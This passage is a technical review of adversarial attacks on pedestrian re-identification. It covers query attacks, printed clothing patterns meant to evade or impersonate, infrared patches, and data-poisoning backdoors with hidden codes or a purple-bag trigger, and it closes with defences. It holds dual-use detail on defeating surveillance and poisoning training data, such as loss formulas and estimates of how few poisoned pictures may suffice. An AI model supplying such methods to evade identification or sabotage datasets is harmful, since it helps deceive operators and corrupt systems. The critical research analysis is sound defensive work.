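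A re-ID system may return only a ranked list, which small changes to an image rarely alter. Suppose the true match is at a distance of 0.40 from the query and the nearest stranger is at 0.52. A change that moves the true match to 0.41 helps the attacker, but the list stays the same. *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval* (2018) gives this as the reason earlier methods of estimating gradients for classifiers do not work for retrieval.

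The list still contains information about the model, because the pictures at the top lie closer to the query in the embedding space than those further down. Each search therefore gives the attacker many triplets. Subramanyam describes QAIR, a 2021 attack on image retrieval that uses the returned pictures in this way. The attacker could also train a surrogate on such triplets, attack it with full access, and then transfer the attack to the original model.

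A universal perturbation further reduces the number of searches, because the attacker needs to find it only once. *Query-UAP* (Liu and Li, 2022) presents such an attack for large re-ID systems.

Ordinary pedestrians cannot search a police or shop camera network, so these attacks suit insiders, customers of a commercial search service, or people who have bought the same software. Operators can make the attacks harder by limiting searches per user and hiding the similarity scores. If exact scores were visible, the attacker in the example would see the distance change from 0.40 to 0.41 and could estimate the gradient almost as easily as with a classifier.

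## Trials with printed patterns worn in front of cameras

Pedestrians can choose what to wear, but they can't edit the pictures surveillance cameras take of them. Attacking with a printed pattern is difficult because they wear the same pattern past every camera, so it appears in both the query picture and the gallery pictures that should match it.

### Why a shared pattern usually helps the search

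As the jacket example showed, a garment that shifts all pictures of its wearer in the same way doesn't prevent a match. A striking print can make the match easier. Suppose a man wears a plain grey shirt, and the embedding of his query image is at 0 degrees and that of his true match is at 20. A stranger in a similar shirt is at 15, so the stranger ranks first. If the man wears a shirt with a large print, his two embeddings might move to 60 and 66 degrees. His true match is then 6 degrees from the query and the stranger is 45 degrees away, so the true match ranks above the stranger.

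A worn pattern therefore has to affect the embedding differently in each camera. *advPattern* (2019), by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, did this by exploiting differences in lighting, colour, background and viewing angle between cameras, which can make a network respond very differently to the same print. Suppose that one feature in the network is zero up to a brightness of 100 and rises by one for each level above that. A printed tone might be recorded as 90 by a camera covering a shaded area and as 130 by one covering a sunny area, giving feature values of 0 and 30. A real network has many thousands of such features, and an attacker who knows its parameters can search for shapes and tones that make its responses differ between cameras.

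### Pushing the cameras apart

Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker has full access to the model but doesn't know when a search will take place or which pictures the operator will use. The attacker prepares by taking photographs of the future wearer from the position of each surveillance camera, for instance with hidden cameras. A program then adds a pattern δ to these photographs and adjusts it to minimise

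$$\sum_{i \neq j} s(x_i',\, x_j')$$

where *x′ᵢ* is the photograph from camera *i* with the pattern added and *s* is the similarity of two embeddings. Only pairs from different cameras count.

A pattern fitted to one photograph per camera might stop working when the wearer takes a few steps. Wang and colleagues therefore photographed people at various distances and angles, and added shifted and rescaled copies of the pictures. At each step, the program draws three pictures of the wearer: *o* and *p* from the same camera, and *q* from another. It then minimises

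$$s(o', q') - \beta\, s(o', p')$$

The first term pushes apart pictures from different cameras, and the second, with weight β, keeps pictures from the same camera together. Suppose one camera's pictures are at 0 and 10 degrees and another's are at 20 and 30. A successful pattern might move the first pair to −30 and −25 and the second to 55 and 60, so that every picture is at least 80 degrees from those of the other camera. The wearer remains easy to recognise within a single camera's view, but this doesn't weaken the attack on a search across cameras.

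For impersonation, the program also uses a picture *t* of the target person and maximises

$$s(o', t) + \lambda_1\, s(o', p') - \lambda_2\, s(o', q')$$

Here λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. The first and last terms partly conflict, because two pictures within 20 degrees of the target can't be more than 40 degrees apart. But both aims can be met. If the target is at 100 degrees and the wearer's pictures from two cameras are at 85 and 115, each is 15 degrees from the target and 30 from the other, so a search with either one ranks the target first. If both pictures were at 85, a search with one would rank the wearer's other picture first.

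### Preparing a pattern for print

A perspective transformation changes the pattern's shape to fit the wearer's body as each camera sees it. During training, the program also randomly blurs the photographs and changes their brightness, so that the pattern doesn't depend on particular weather or a sharp picture.

Printers can't reproduce every colour, so Wang and colleagues exclude very bright and very saturated ones from the search. They first tried adding a penalty for unprintable colours, but found it hard to balance against the other aims.

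A smoothness term, called total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$TV(\delta) = \sum_i \sqrt{(\partial_x \delta)_i^2 + (\partial_y \delta)_i^2}$$

Here ∂*ₓ* and ∂*ᵧ* are again the differences between pixel *i* and its neighbours across and down. Along a single row, a jump from 0 to 100 costs 100, and so does a gradual rise in ten steps of 10. With the squared differences that Ding and colleagues used for their universal perturbation, the jump would cost 10,000 and the gradual rise only 1,000. Total variation therefore penalises speckle but tolerates sharp borders between even areas, which suits a printed logo. (The published formula for impersonation adds this term to a quantity that the program maximises, which would reward speckle. The sign is presumably a misprint.)

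The program sets no perturbation budget, because a camera several metres away has to pick up the pattern. Instead, it confines the pattern to the outline of a logo or graffiti to make it look like ordinary decoration. Wang and colleagues don't report whether observers found the finished clothes suspicious.

### Five wearers and fourteen positions

Wang and colleagues put three cameras on campus streets and collected 10,800 pictures of 30 people, a dataset they call PRCS. They attacked two models. Model A learned both to identify people and to judge whether two pictures show the same person, while model B learned only to identify people.

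In the physical trial, five of the 30 people wore printed patterns attached to their clothes and were photographed at 14 positions in front of each camera. The trial tested evasion on model A and impersonation on model B. The gallery for each search included 12 pictures of the wearer with the pattern on, taken by other cameras, so a change of clothes between query and gallery can't explain the results.

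The table gives the rank-1 score, in percent, at each position, with distances and angles measured from the third camera. For evasion, a low score means the attack worked. For impersonation, the score is the share of searches in which the target ranked first, so a high score means success.

| Position | Distance (m) | Angle (degrees) | Evasion: wearer ranked first | Impersonation: target ranked first |
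|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.39 | 24.2 | 0 | 40 |
| 2 | 5.31 | 19.8 | 20 | 80 |
| 3 | 6.26 | 16.7 | 20 | 0 |
| 4 | 7.23 | 14.4 | 20 | 80 |
| 5 | 8.20 | 12.7 | 20 | 20 |
| 6 | 5.38 | 42.0 | 0 | 40 |
| 7 | 6.16 | 35.8 | 40 | 40 |
| 8 | 7.00 | 31.0 | 0 | 80 |
| 9 | 7.87 | 27.2 | 0 | 40 |
| 10 | 8.77 | 24.2 | 40 | 40 |
| 11 | 7.36 | 47.2 | 20 | 60 |
| 12 | 8.07 | 42.0 | 60 | 80 |
| 13 | 8.84 | 37.6 | 80 | 40 |
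| 14 | 9.65 | 34.0 | 40 | 20 |

Wang and colleagues summarise the evasion result as a fall in rank-1 from 87.9% to 27.1%, but 87.9% is model A's score on the whole 30-person test set, not on the five wearers. For the wearers, they list the drop at each position, which always adds up to 100% with the remaining rank-1. The model must therefore have found all five people at every position without the pattern.

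The second figure, 27.1%, also seems to be wrong, because the 14 evasion scores average 25.7%. An error of 20 points in a single score could explain the difference. Elsewhere, Wang and colleagues give the average drop as 62.2 points, which is exactly 87.9 minus 25.7. The table supports a fall from 100% to 25.7%, a larger effect than they claim.

However, this result comes from very few people. Wang and colleagues ran 100 searches per position, but every score is a multiple of 20. Apparently each wearer's searches at a given position either all succeeded or all failed, so repeating them added no information. The 25.7% corresponds to 18 matches among 70 combinations of wearer and position, and one person can account for a 20-point difference between two positions.

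Evasion failed most often at positions 12 and 13, where the model still found three and four of the five wearers, respectively. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the greater distances and angles, which make the pattern harder for the camera to capture. Results from the other positions support the explanation for distance. At the nine positions within 8 metres, the model found the wearer in 6 of 45 cases, compared with 12 of 25 further away. The evidence on angle is weaker, since the model found only one of the five wearers at the steepest angle, 47 degrees.

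Even when the pattern kept the wearer out of the top result, an operator might have found them a little further down the list. The average mAP was 25.2% with the pattern and 86.3% without it, the latter calculated by adding back the published drop. If the correct images were at ranks 4, 8, 12 and so on, rank-1 accuracy would be zero and average precision would be 25%, but an operator checking the first ten results would see the wearer twice. Wang and colleagues report no rank-5 or rank-10 scores for the printed patterns, so how often this would happen is unclear.

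### What the attack lost between screen and street

Before printing anything, Wang and colleagues pasted patterns onto pictures of all 30 people. The next table compares evasion of model A in this digital test and in the printed test. The digital scores come from pictures that the program had not used to make the patterns.

| Test | Rank-1 (%) | mAP (%) | Similarity between pictures of the same person |
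|---|---|---|---|
| 30 people, no pattern | 87.9 | 78.6 | 0.876 |
| 30 people, digital pattern | 4.2 | 7.3 | 0.479 |
| 5 wearers, no pattern | 100 | 86.3 | 0.836 |
| 5 wearers, printed pattern | 25.7 | 25.2 | 0.692 |

The digital patterns lowered the similarity by about 0.40 and the printed ones by 0.14, so printing removed nearly two thirds of the attack's effect on similarity. The mAP drop rate fell much less, from 91% to 71%. A modest fall in similarity can completely change a ranking, because pictures of other people only have to be slightly more similar to the query than the wearer's own pictures are.

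How much a printed pattern disrupts matching depends on how similar the strangers in the gallery are to the wearer. In the digital test, the gallery contained the other 29 people from PRCS and 750 people from Market-1501, and the physical trial probably used the same strangers. The 750 were filmed by different cameras on another campus, so many of their images may have differed too much in style to rank above the wearer's own. The printed patterns might have caused more mismatches if the gallery had included hundreds of strangers filmed by the same three cameras as the wearer.

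The trial can't show which physical change weakened the attack. Inaccurate colours, folds in the cloth and small errors in the perspective transformation could all have contributed. Photographing the printed pattern on a flat board and then on a person would help separate the effect of printing the pattern from the effect of wearing it.

Impersonation was also clearly weaker with printed patterns than in the digital tests. The average rank-1 for the target was 47.1%, or 33 of the 70 combinations of wearer and position. The printed patterns had targets from both Market-1501 and PRCS, and the digital rank-1 on the same model, model B, was 68.7% for Market-1501 targets and 78.4% for PRCS targets. Wang and colleagues leave out the three worst positions to get 56.4%, which they call close to the digital result for Market-1501 targets, but the closest digital score, 55.8%, is from model A.

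At position 3, impersonation failed for all five wearers, but it worked for four of them at the positions about a metre nearer and a metre further away. Distance and angle can't easily explain this. The average similarity to the target was 0.728 at position 3 and 0.737 at position 4, where rank-1 was 80%, so small changes in similarity may have decided the outcome. If so, a wearer moving through the scene would pass for the target in only some pictures.

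When impersonation failed in the digital tests, the top match was sometimes the wearer and sometimes a third person. On model B, with targets from PRCS, the target ranked first in 78.4% of searches, the wearer in 16.7%, and a third person in about 5%. On model A, with targets from Market-1501, the target ranked first in 55.8% and the wearer in 14.1%. In the other 30% or so, a third person ranked first, so the attack hid the wearer without producing the intended match.

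Both models were much weaker than the best of their time. They scored 77.8% and 74.5% rank-1 on Market-1501, compared with 96.2% for the best model in the 2020 survey. Wang and colleagues left attacks on unknown models to future work. They also made the patterns from photographs taken by the three cameras used in the test, so the trial did not test whether the patterns work on other cameras. Each additional camera makes the task harder, because the pattern has to separate every pair of views, and the number of pairs rises from three with three cameras to 45 with ten.

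### Edge-Attack and infrared cameras

When an operator compares colour pictures with infrared ones, a printed garment may look different in the query and the gallery for another reason, which is that the two cameras record different kinds of light. Su, Li and Gong tested such clothing in *Generative Adversarial Patches for Physical Attacks on Cross-Modal Pedestrian Re-Identification*, using a method called Edge-Attack that needs no access to the target model.

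Edge-Attack targets outlines, such as the hem of a jacket or the edge of a bag, because these usually appear in both colour and infrared pictures. An existing edge-detection network first produces five maps of the outlines at different levels of detail. A second network condenses the maps into a list of numbers. It is trained to produce similar lists for colour and infrared pictures of the same person, and different lists for pictures of other people.

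A generator then takes random noise and the list for a person's colour pictures, and outputs a patch. It learns to make the outlines in the patched colour picture differ from those in the infrared picture. Su and colleagues say that they want to maximise the distance between the two lists, but the paper gives this distance as the loss, and minimising it would make the outlines more alike. The edge network replaces a surrogate re-ID model. Su and colleagues call its training self-supervised, but it groups pictures by person, which requires identity labels.

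On stored pictures from SYSU-MM01, the patches cut the rank-1 accuracy of AGW, a model that matches colour images with infrared ones, from 47.5% to 1.1%. The right person was among the first ten results in 11.2% of searches and among the first twenty in 21.8%. All three rates are close to chance, because a random ordering of the 95 people in the test set, counting each person once, would give 1.1%, 10.5% and 21.1%.

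The content of the patches mattered a great deal in this test. When Su and colleagues removed all five outline maps from the generator's input, the resulting patches lowered rank-1 accuracy by only three points, to 44.6%, so covering part of the clothing with a patch had little effect on the model by itself.

For the physical trial, Su and colleagues made camouflage-style clothes from the patches and tested three wearers, with AGW as the target. The gallery held six people whom they had photographed themselves and 14 from SYSU-MM01. They ran 20 tests for each wearer in each search direction, replacing half of the people in the gallery between tests. These are the averages for the three wearers, in percent:

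| Search | Clothes | Rank-1 | Rank-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared query, colour gallery | Ordinary | 83.3 | 100 |
| Infrared query, colour gallery | Adversarial | 0 | 8.3 |
| Colour query, infrared gallery | Ordinary | 71.7 | 100 |
| Colour query, infrared gallery | Adversarial | 0 | 11.7 |

With 20 people in the gallery, random guessing would put the right person first in 5% of searches and among the first five in 25%. The scores with the adversarial clothes were lower, so the clothes must have pushed the correct matches down the list. The computed pattern could have caused this, but so could wearing clothes that look very different from those in the gallery.

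Su and colleagues don't say which clothes the wearers had on in the gallery pictures. Their formulas add the patch to the colour picture and leave the infrared picture unchanged. If they followed the formulas and compared colour pictures of the new clothes with infrared pictures of the old ones, the trial also tested the effect of changing clothes.

If the wearers had the adversarial clothes on in both types of picture, the shared pattern is again a problem. Whether a print shows up in infrared depends on its dyes. If it disappears, it would produce the difference assumed in the formulas, but if it remains visible, it would add the same outlines to both pictures and might help the search. Su and colleagues don't report how their clothes looked in infrared.

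### What an ordinary change of clothes does

Changing clothes can defeat a re-ID model without an adversarial pattern. *Two-Stage Prompt Learning* (2026) compares models on PRCC, which has 221 people in two outfits each, and LTCC, which has 152 people in up to 14 outfits. The table gives CLIP-ReID's rank-1 scores in percent. In the last column, the gallery includes pictures of each person in the clothes they wear in the query, and possibly in other clothes.

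| Dataset | Same clothes | Changed clothes | Gallery includes the same clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRCC | 100 | 61.5 | 99.5 |
| LTCC | 84.7 | 36.2 | 76.7 |

CLIP-ReID's score fell by 38.5 points on PRCC and 48.5 on LTCC when people changed clothes. A plain ResNet-50 scored even lower than CLIP-ReID after a clothing change, with 55.0% on PRCC and 34.0% on LTCC, according to Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) in *QA-ReID*. The method in *Two-Stage Prompt Learning* uses separate instructions for searches with and without a change of clothes. It reached 68.0% on PRCC and 53.6% on LTCC, so even a recent model designed for this problem makes many mistakes.

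A change of clothes hardly affects rank-1 accuracy on PRCC if the gallery also contains a picture in the old clothes, because the model can match that picture instead. The clothes in the gallery therefore matter as much as those in the query, and a trial that doesn't report both is hard to interpret.

Models that match colour pictures with infrared ones may depend on clothing even more. In *CMCC-ReID*, Xu, Wang and Niu (2026) built a dataset of 214 people who wear one outfit in the infrared pictures and another in the colour pictures. SAAI, a leading model for matching the two types of picture, did worse on this dataset than a plain ResNet-50. Xu and colleagues explain that such models can learn to match the clothing instead of the person. When they added SAAI's main component to a model that had learned to ignore clothes, accuracy improved moderately.

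Xu and colleagues' results make the missing control in the Edge-Attack trial more important, although they didn't attack these models or test Edge-Attack's garments. Su and colleagues compared the adversarial clothes only with the wearers' ordinary clothes. If new clothes without an adversarial pattern would have lowered rank-1 from 83.3% to 30%, the pattern would account for only 30 points of the reported 83.3-point drop. If new clothes alone would have lowered rank-1 to zero, the trial would provide no evidence that the pattern worked.

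A better trial would photograph each wearer in at least three outfits: their usual clothes, new clothes with an ordinary camouflage print, and the adversarial clothes. The two new outfits should have similar colours and cover the same parts of the body. Each new outfit should be tested twice, once worn only in the query images and once worn in both the query and gallery images. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) describes a trial with such controls for clothing that hides people from detectors. Its five volunteers also wore ordinary clothes and clothes with random patterns.

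The advPattern trial also lacked an ordinary print as a control, but this matters less because its query and gallery pictures showed the same pattern. An ordinary print in both would probably have made the pictures easier to match. The fall to 25.7% is therefore better evidence of an adversarial effect than Edge-Attack's larger fall to zero.

Wang and colleagues considered changing the wearer's appearance between cameras as an alternative to advPattern, but rejected it because it might attract the attention of human supervisors. However, taking off a coat out of view of the cameras requires neither the model's parameters nor photographs from the camera positions. On LTCC, changed clothes alone reduced CLIP-ReID's rank-1 accuracy to 36.2%. Galleries and models differ too much for a direct comparison with advPattern's 25.7%, but testing both methods on the same people would show whether a computed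 pattern offers any advantage over changing clothes. The pattern's clearest advantage is impersonation, because an ordinary change of clothes is likely to produce a match with a chosen person only if the wearer copies that person's outfit.

### No worn trials from 2025 or 2026

There appear to be no published trials from 2025 or 2026 in which people wore adversarial patterns to defeat an ordinary re-ID model. Backdoor attacks with worn triggers, as in *DiffPhysBA* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), require the attacker to tamper with the training data first. Newer proposals for physical attacks, such as the patches in *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, have so far been tested only digitally.

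In *AdvPull*, a course project at Xidian University, Wu, Su and Shi (2025) designed clothing patches made of aerogel, a light insulating material. The patch's surface texture is meant to alter colour pictures, and its temperature to alter infrared ones. This would address the problem of the shared pattern, since the same patch would change the two cameras' pictures differently. In a simulation on stored pictures, the attack reduced AGW's rank-1 to 0.0% on SYSU-MM01 and 0.01% on RegDB. But the infrared cameras in SYSU-MM01 record reflected light, not heat, so the patch's temperature wouldn't have the simulated effect on them. RegDB is a more suitable test because it uses thermal cameras, but Wu and colleagues report no photographs of people wearing the patches.

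The physical evidence for evasion and impersonation with printed patterns comes from eight wearers and three models, all from 2021 or earlier. Nobody seems to have published a trial of worn patterns against a transformer. Digital attacks that transfer to unknown models were generally less effective against transformers than against convolutional networks.

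## Backdoors planted in the training data

advPattern and the other attacks so far start from a finished model and exploit weaknesses it already has. In a backdoor attack, the attacker creates the weakness by altering some of the training pictures. The engineers then train the model as usual, and it still matches ordinary pictures well. But when a picture contains the trigger, which may be a faint pattern or a real object, its embedding moves to where the attacker wants it. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) describes an early version of this attack, in which the attacker adds a few samples to the training data and never touches the learning system itself.

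### Why a trigger cannot simply name a person

An attacker can backdoor a classifier by adding a sticker to pictures of many people and labeling all of them as person 7. The classifier learns to associate the sticker with person 7. In re-ID, engineers discard the classifier after training, and the operator is unlikely to search for person 7. The remaining network still maps all pictures with the sticker to the same region of the embedding space.

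If a woman wears the sticker only in the query picture, her embedding moves away from those of her gallery pictures and she can evade the search. If she wears it in front of both cameras, her pictures still match each other, as they would if she wore a printed shirt, unless other people in the gallery wear the sticker too.

Impersonation is harder still. *BadHash* (2022), which presents a backdoor attack on image retrieval, explains that images with a trigger tend to form their own cluster. This cluster can fool a classifier just by falling on the target's side of a decision boundary. A search returns the nearest images, however, so the cluster has to lie among the target's own images. A fixed trigger places images in one region, which can't be close to everyone the attacker might want to impersonate.

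### A hidden code for each target

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack With Dynamic Triggers Against Person Re-Identification*, addressed this by computing a different trigger for each target. They call the setting "all-to-unknown", because the target can be anyone, including people who don't appear in the training data. Their attack, DT-IBA, produces the altered picture

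$$x' = T\bigl(x,\, H(r)\bigr)$$

where *x* is the picture to alter and *r* is a reference picture of the target. The network *H* condenses the reference picture into a code of 128 bits. The network *T* hides this code in *x* as faint changes spread over the whole picture. During training, a decoder tries to read the code back, so *T* learns to make changes that are hard to see but still carry the code. Neither network uses the re-ID model under attack.

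To plant the backdoor, the attacker hides the codes of odd-numbered people in pictures of even-numbered people and changes the labels to match. For example, pictures of Ann and Carl that contain Bob's code are both labeled "Bob". These pictures have only the code in common, so the model learns to rely on it. Market-1501 has about 750 people in its training set, which gives about 375 different codes. With so many examples, the model can learn to respond to codes in general, including new ones.

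The researchers poisoned about 37.5% of the training pictures. They tested FastReID, BOT and AGW in two sizes each, and also MGN, PCB and HRNet-18, on Market-1501 and DukeMTMC-reID. An impersonation counts as successful if the target appears anywhere in the first ten results. In a test of different poisoning rates, the success rate was 91.9% with 38.8% of the pictures poisoned and 96.9% with 75%. Clean accuracy, the share of ordinary queries with a correct picture in the first ten results, stayed at 96.7% or higher. This measure would not detect a fall in rank-1 accuracy if the right person slipped from first place to fifth. In the evasion attack, FastReID returned a correct picture in its first ten results for only 1.07% of altered queries.

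The impersonation result is weaker than it looks because Sun and colleagues define success using gallery pictures of the target that carry the same hidden code as the query. The model therefore matches two altered pictures by their shared code. An attacker would have to edit the operator's stored pictures of the target as well as the query, which is much harder than editing the query alone.

The code probably could not match a new person's unaltered pictures. The paper names MD5 as the hash function, which turns even very similar inputs into unrelated codes. If the attack works this way, a code contains no usable information about what a new person looks like. Replacing the codes with random noise cut the success rate to 0.83%, which the researchers take as proof that the reference picture is necessary. But fresh noise in every picture would also remove the shared tag. Giving each target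 one fixed random code would show whether the reference picture contributes anything beyond that tag.

DT-IBA is also purely digital. The attacker has to edit the query image after the camera has taken it, and the attack was not tested with printed or worn triggers.

### A purple bag as the trigger

In DiffPhysBA, a 2024 attack by members of the same group, the attacker uses a diffusion model to add a purple shoulder bag to training pictures, and later carries a real one past the cameras.

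A program first estimates the person's pose and marks the area between shoulder and wrist. The diffusion model then fills this area, guided by a photograph of the bag and a short caption. Such models learn mostly from sharp, general pictures, so in a small surveillance crop the bag can look pasted on. Sun and colleagues correct this without retraining the diffusion model. The model removes noise from the picture step by step, and at each step they adjust its noise estimate *ε*:

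$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon + s\,\nabla_{z} L_{\text{ReID}}$$

Here *z* is the diffusion model's internal encoding of the unfinished picture, and *s* sets the strength of the adjustment. The loss comes from an existing re-ID model and is low when that model still recognises the person, both from the whole body and from horizontal strips of it. The diffusion model subtracts the estimated noise, so adding the gradient to that estimate moves the picture towards a lower loss.

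The guidance seems to make real bags trigger the backdoor more often. When the researchers simply pasted a bag into the training pictures, a real bag triggered the backdoor in PCB in 43.8% of cases. Using the diffusion model without guidance raised this to 57.9%, and adding guidance raised it to 69.4%.

The physical test used 2,478 pictures of 141 volunteers, taken indoors and outdoors, with and without a purple bag. The trials of printed patterns had far fewer people, with five and three wearers. The table shows results for models trained on Market-1501 with 20% of the pictures poisoned. "Normal" models had no poisoned training data. All scores are the percentage of searches with the right picture, or the target's picture, in the first ten results.

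| Model | Clean accuracy, normal / poisoned | Target found, drawn bag | Target found, real bag | Wearer found, real bag, normal / poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 98.8 / 96.0 | 96.4 | 94.4 | 61.2 / 7.5 |
| ConvNeXt | 97.8 / 95.0 | 96.8 | 91.8 | 53.0 / 11.2 |
| AGW | 99.0 / 98.9 | 95.7 | 82.3 | 15.3 / 6.4 |
| BOT | 99.0 / 98.9 | 96.5 | 84.1 | 19.0 / 7.0 |
| PCB | 97.1 / 95.2 | 95.8 | 69.4 | 52.4 / 14.2 |
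| HRNet-18 | 97.9 / 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.5 | 53.4 / 16.6 |

The abstract gives a success rate above 90% in both the digital and the physical tests. With real bags, only Swin and ConvNeXt reached that level, and the average over the six models was 84%.

The evidence for evasion is good for four of the models. Swin found the wearer in 61.2% of searches after normal training and in 7.5% after poisoned training, so the bag alone can't explain the drop. AGW and BOT rarely found the wearer even without a backdoor, because the volunteers' pictures differ so much from Market-1501, so their scores provide little evidence about the attack.

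The impersonation experiment lacks a control score for how often a normal model puts the target in the first ten results, and it is unclear from the main text whether the target's gallery pictures also show a purple bag. If they do, a normal model might often match one purple bag with another.

On MSMT17, between 69% and 89% of searches with a real bag found the target. Some of the normal models' scores there are probably copying errors, because different networks have scores that are identical to the second decimal. Poisoning also lowered clean accuracy more on this dataset, from 84.2% to 67.3% for AGW and from 72.4% to 52.6% for HRNet-18. A vendor who had trained the same model on clean data would notice such a loss.

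The attack can put the target in the first ten results without removing the wearer. In a further test with 50 computer-generated pedestrians, the poisoned PCB found the target in 66.4% of searches and the wearer in 86.8%. A normal PCB found the wearer in 91.2%. An operator looking through the list would usually see both people.

### Defences against the two attacks

Fine-pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, since these may serve the backdoor. Pruning lowered the success rates of both attacks, but it also lowered accuracy on clean images. With DT-IBA, success rate and accuracy fell at a similar rate, so no amount of pruning removed the backdoor while keeping the model useful.

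The other defences tested on DT-IBA look for the trigger in the picture. A detector of unnatural fine detail accepted 98.7% of the altered Market-1501 pictures as clean. Februus repaints the area that most influences the model, but the attack still succeeded 93.8% of the time because the code is spread over the whole picture. Three detectors of hidden messages were 49% to 50% accurate, no better than guessing, even though they were trained on pictures made with StegaStamp, the method DT-IBA builds on.

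Sun and colleagues tested DiffPhysBA against a defence called CBD, which relies on networks learning a backdoor sooner than their real task. It trains one model briefly to capture the backdoor, then trains a second model to depend on different information. On Market-1501, CBD reduced the attack's success rate with real bags only from 94.4% to 86.5% for Swin and from 69.4% to 66.8% for PCB. The researchers attribute this to the trigger's resemblance to normal pedestrian features. Bags are a useful clue for matching people, so a defence that taught the model to ignore them would probably reduce accuracy.

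DiffPhysBA seems to be the latest published backdoor attack on re-ID, and nobody appears to have published a defence designed for re-ID backdoors. The closest later work is on face recognition, which also compares embeddings of people who were not in the training data.

Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, planted backdoors in five face recognition networks by poisoning data alone. The networks matched two different people in up to 100% of cases when both wore the trigger, but in at most 15.2% when only one did. This supports the suspicion that DT-IBA's high scores depend on the code in the gallery pictures. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes an earlier "master key" that matched any enrolled user in over 90% of cases, but the attacker controlled the whole training process, and the system used a network to judge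 each pair of faces.

An attacker could still use a trigger that only makes people carrying it match each other. An accomplice would carry the purple bag past the cameras, and an operator searching for the attacker, who carries the same bag, would find the accomplice. It is uncertain how long such a match lasts. In a trial with ten people and a beige sticky note as the trigger, Le Roux and colleagues got about 70% of false matches through a complete face recognition system when both pictures were taken on the same day, but only about 20% when they were taken on different days.

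They also noticed that networks learn a poisoned identity faster than normal ones. Their defence, Early Identity Pruning, removes the ten identities the network learns fastest in early training, one every 500 batches. It stopped the backdoor in all five networks, and accuracy on clean faces remained normal. The defence should work against attacks that give all poisoned pictures the same label. It would probably fail against DT-IBA, which spreads the poisoned pictures over about 375 people in Market-1501, so removing ten people would leave nearly all the poison in place.

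Buyers of a finished model can look for signs of a backdoor, even though they can't remove identities from the training data. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) searched a compromised network for natural triggers such as green sunglasses or a red hat. The true trigger was among their five best guesses in 74% of cases, compared with 56% for a brute-force search. *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (2024) proposes running two models side by side. According to Le Roux and colleagues, this requires at least one model known to be clean, which a buyer may not have.

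### Who could plant the pictures

*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) calls manipulating the training data "far from feasible", because attackers often don't know the system. This objection is fair for a pedestrian who wants to avoid one shop's cameras, but less convincing for an employee of the vendor, a labelling contractor or someone who distributes datasets. Copies of DukeMTMC-reID stayed online after Duke withdrew the original, and anyone hosting a copy could alter it before others download it. A buyer who has an older copy could detect the changes by comparing the files.

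The number of pictures that must be poisoned also limits who could carry out these attacks. A training set the size of Market-1501's, with about 750 people and 17 pictures each, has roughly 12,750 pictures. DT-IBA's poisoning rate of 37.5% would mean poisoning about 4,800 of them, and DiffPhysBA's rate of 20% would mean 2,550, so the attacker would need control over much of the dataset.

The attacker may need to poison far fewer pictures. In the face recognition tests, poisoning 0.05% of the pictures worked almost every time, while poisoning 0.01% failed. Le Roux and colleagues attribute the failure to too many batches having no poisoned picture. Their batches held 1,024 pictures, so 0.05% is about one poisoned picture in every two batches. If the same frequency were enough for re-ID with batches of 64, the attacker would need to poison about 0.8% of the pictures, or 100 in this example.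 A single dishonest contractor could easily alter that many, but nobody has tested whether this would be enough for re-ID.

Checking labels is probably the best defence against the published attacks. As *Backdoor Learning* (2020) points out, an invisible trigger doesn't hide a mismatch between a picture and its label. In DT-IBA's training data, more than a third of the pictures would show someone other than the person named. An existing clean re-ID model could flag most of them automatically, because their embeddings would lie far from those of other pictures with the same label. DiffPhysBA's guidance keeps each person recognisable, which should make any false label easier to spot. And if all 2,550 pictures had the same target's label, counting the pictures per person would expose the attack.

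An attacker could avoid false labels by adding the trigger only to real pictures of the target. Dao, Doan and Wong developed such an attack for physical triggers in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, because people inspecting the data could notice changed labels. Keeping the labels correct may make the attack less reliable against models that produce embeddings. In one face recognition system that Le Roux and colleagues tested, a small patch produced false matches in 97.8% of cases with changed labels and 4.1% with correct ones. However, a large mask pattern reached 97.5% with correct labels.

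A buyer could also retrain the model on trusted pictures from their own cameras. *A general approach to enhance the survivability of backdoor attacks* (2024) reports a face recognition test with 14 pictures per person, in which ordinary fine-tuning cut a simple backdoor's success rate from 83% to 3%. Re-ID datasets have similarly few pictures per person, so fine-tuning might work there too. But the DT-IBA backdoor largely survived fine-pruning, which includes fine-tuning, for as long as the model remained accurate. The heavy poisoning in that test may explain the difference, and repeating it with 1% of the pictures poisoned would help to confirm this or rule it out.

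## Adversarial training as a defence

Fine-tuning on trusted pictures may remove a planted backdoor, but it leaves the weaknesses that digital attacks exploit in any ordinary re-ID model. Adversarial training aims to reduce those weaknesses. Engineers attack the training pictures and teach the model to match the attacked versions with the right person. Zhou and colleagues call it the most reliable defence that experiments have found, but its published results need careful reading. One early version scored 74% mAP under attack in one test and 0.3% in another, mostly because the testers used different models to compute the attack.

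### An attack inside every training step

Adversarial training has two nested parts. Here θ stands for the network's parameters, *x* for a training picture, δ for the change to it and ε for the perturbation budget.

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[L_{\text{train}}(\theta,\, x+\delta^{*})\bigr] \quad \text{where} \quad \delta^{*} = \arg\max_{|\delta_i| \le \epsilon} L_{\text{metric}}(\theta,\, x+\delta)$$

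The expression on the right describes the attacker's search for the change within the budget that most disrupts the distances between embeddings, and the one on the left describes the engineers' search for parameters that keep the average training loss low even on the altered images. Nobody can solve the attacker's problem exactly, so the program approximates a solution by holding the network fixed and taking a few signed gradient steps on the images. It then holds the images fixed and updates the network once.

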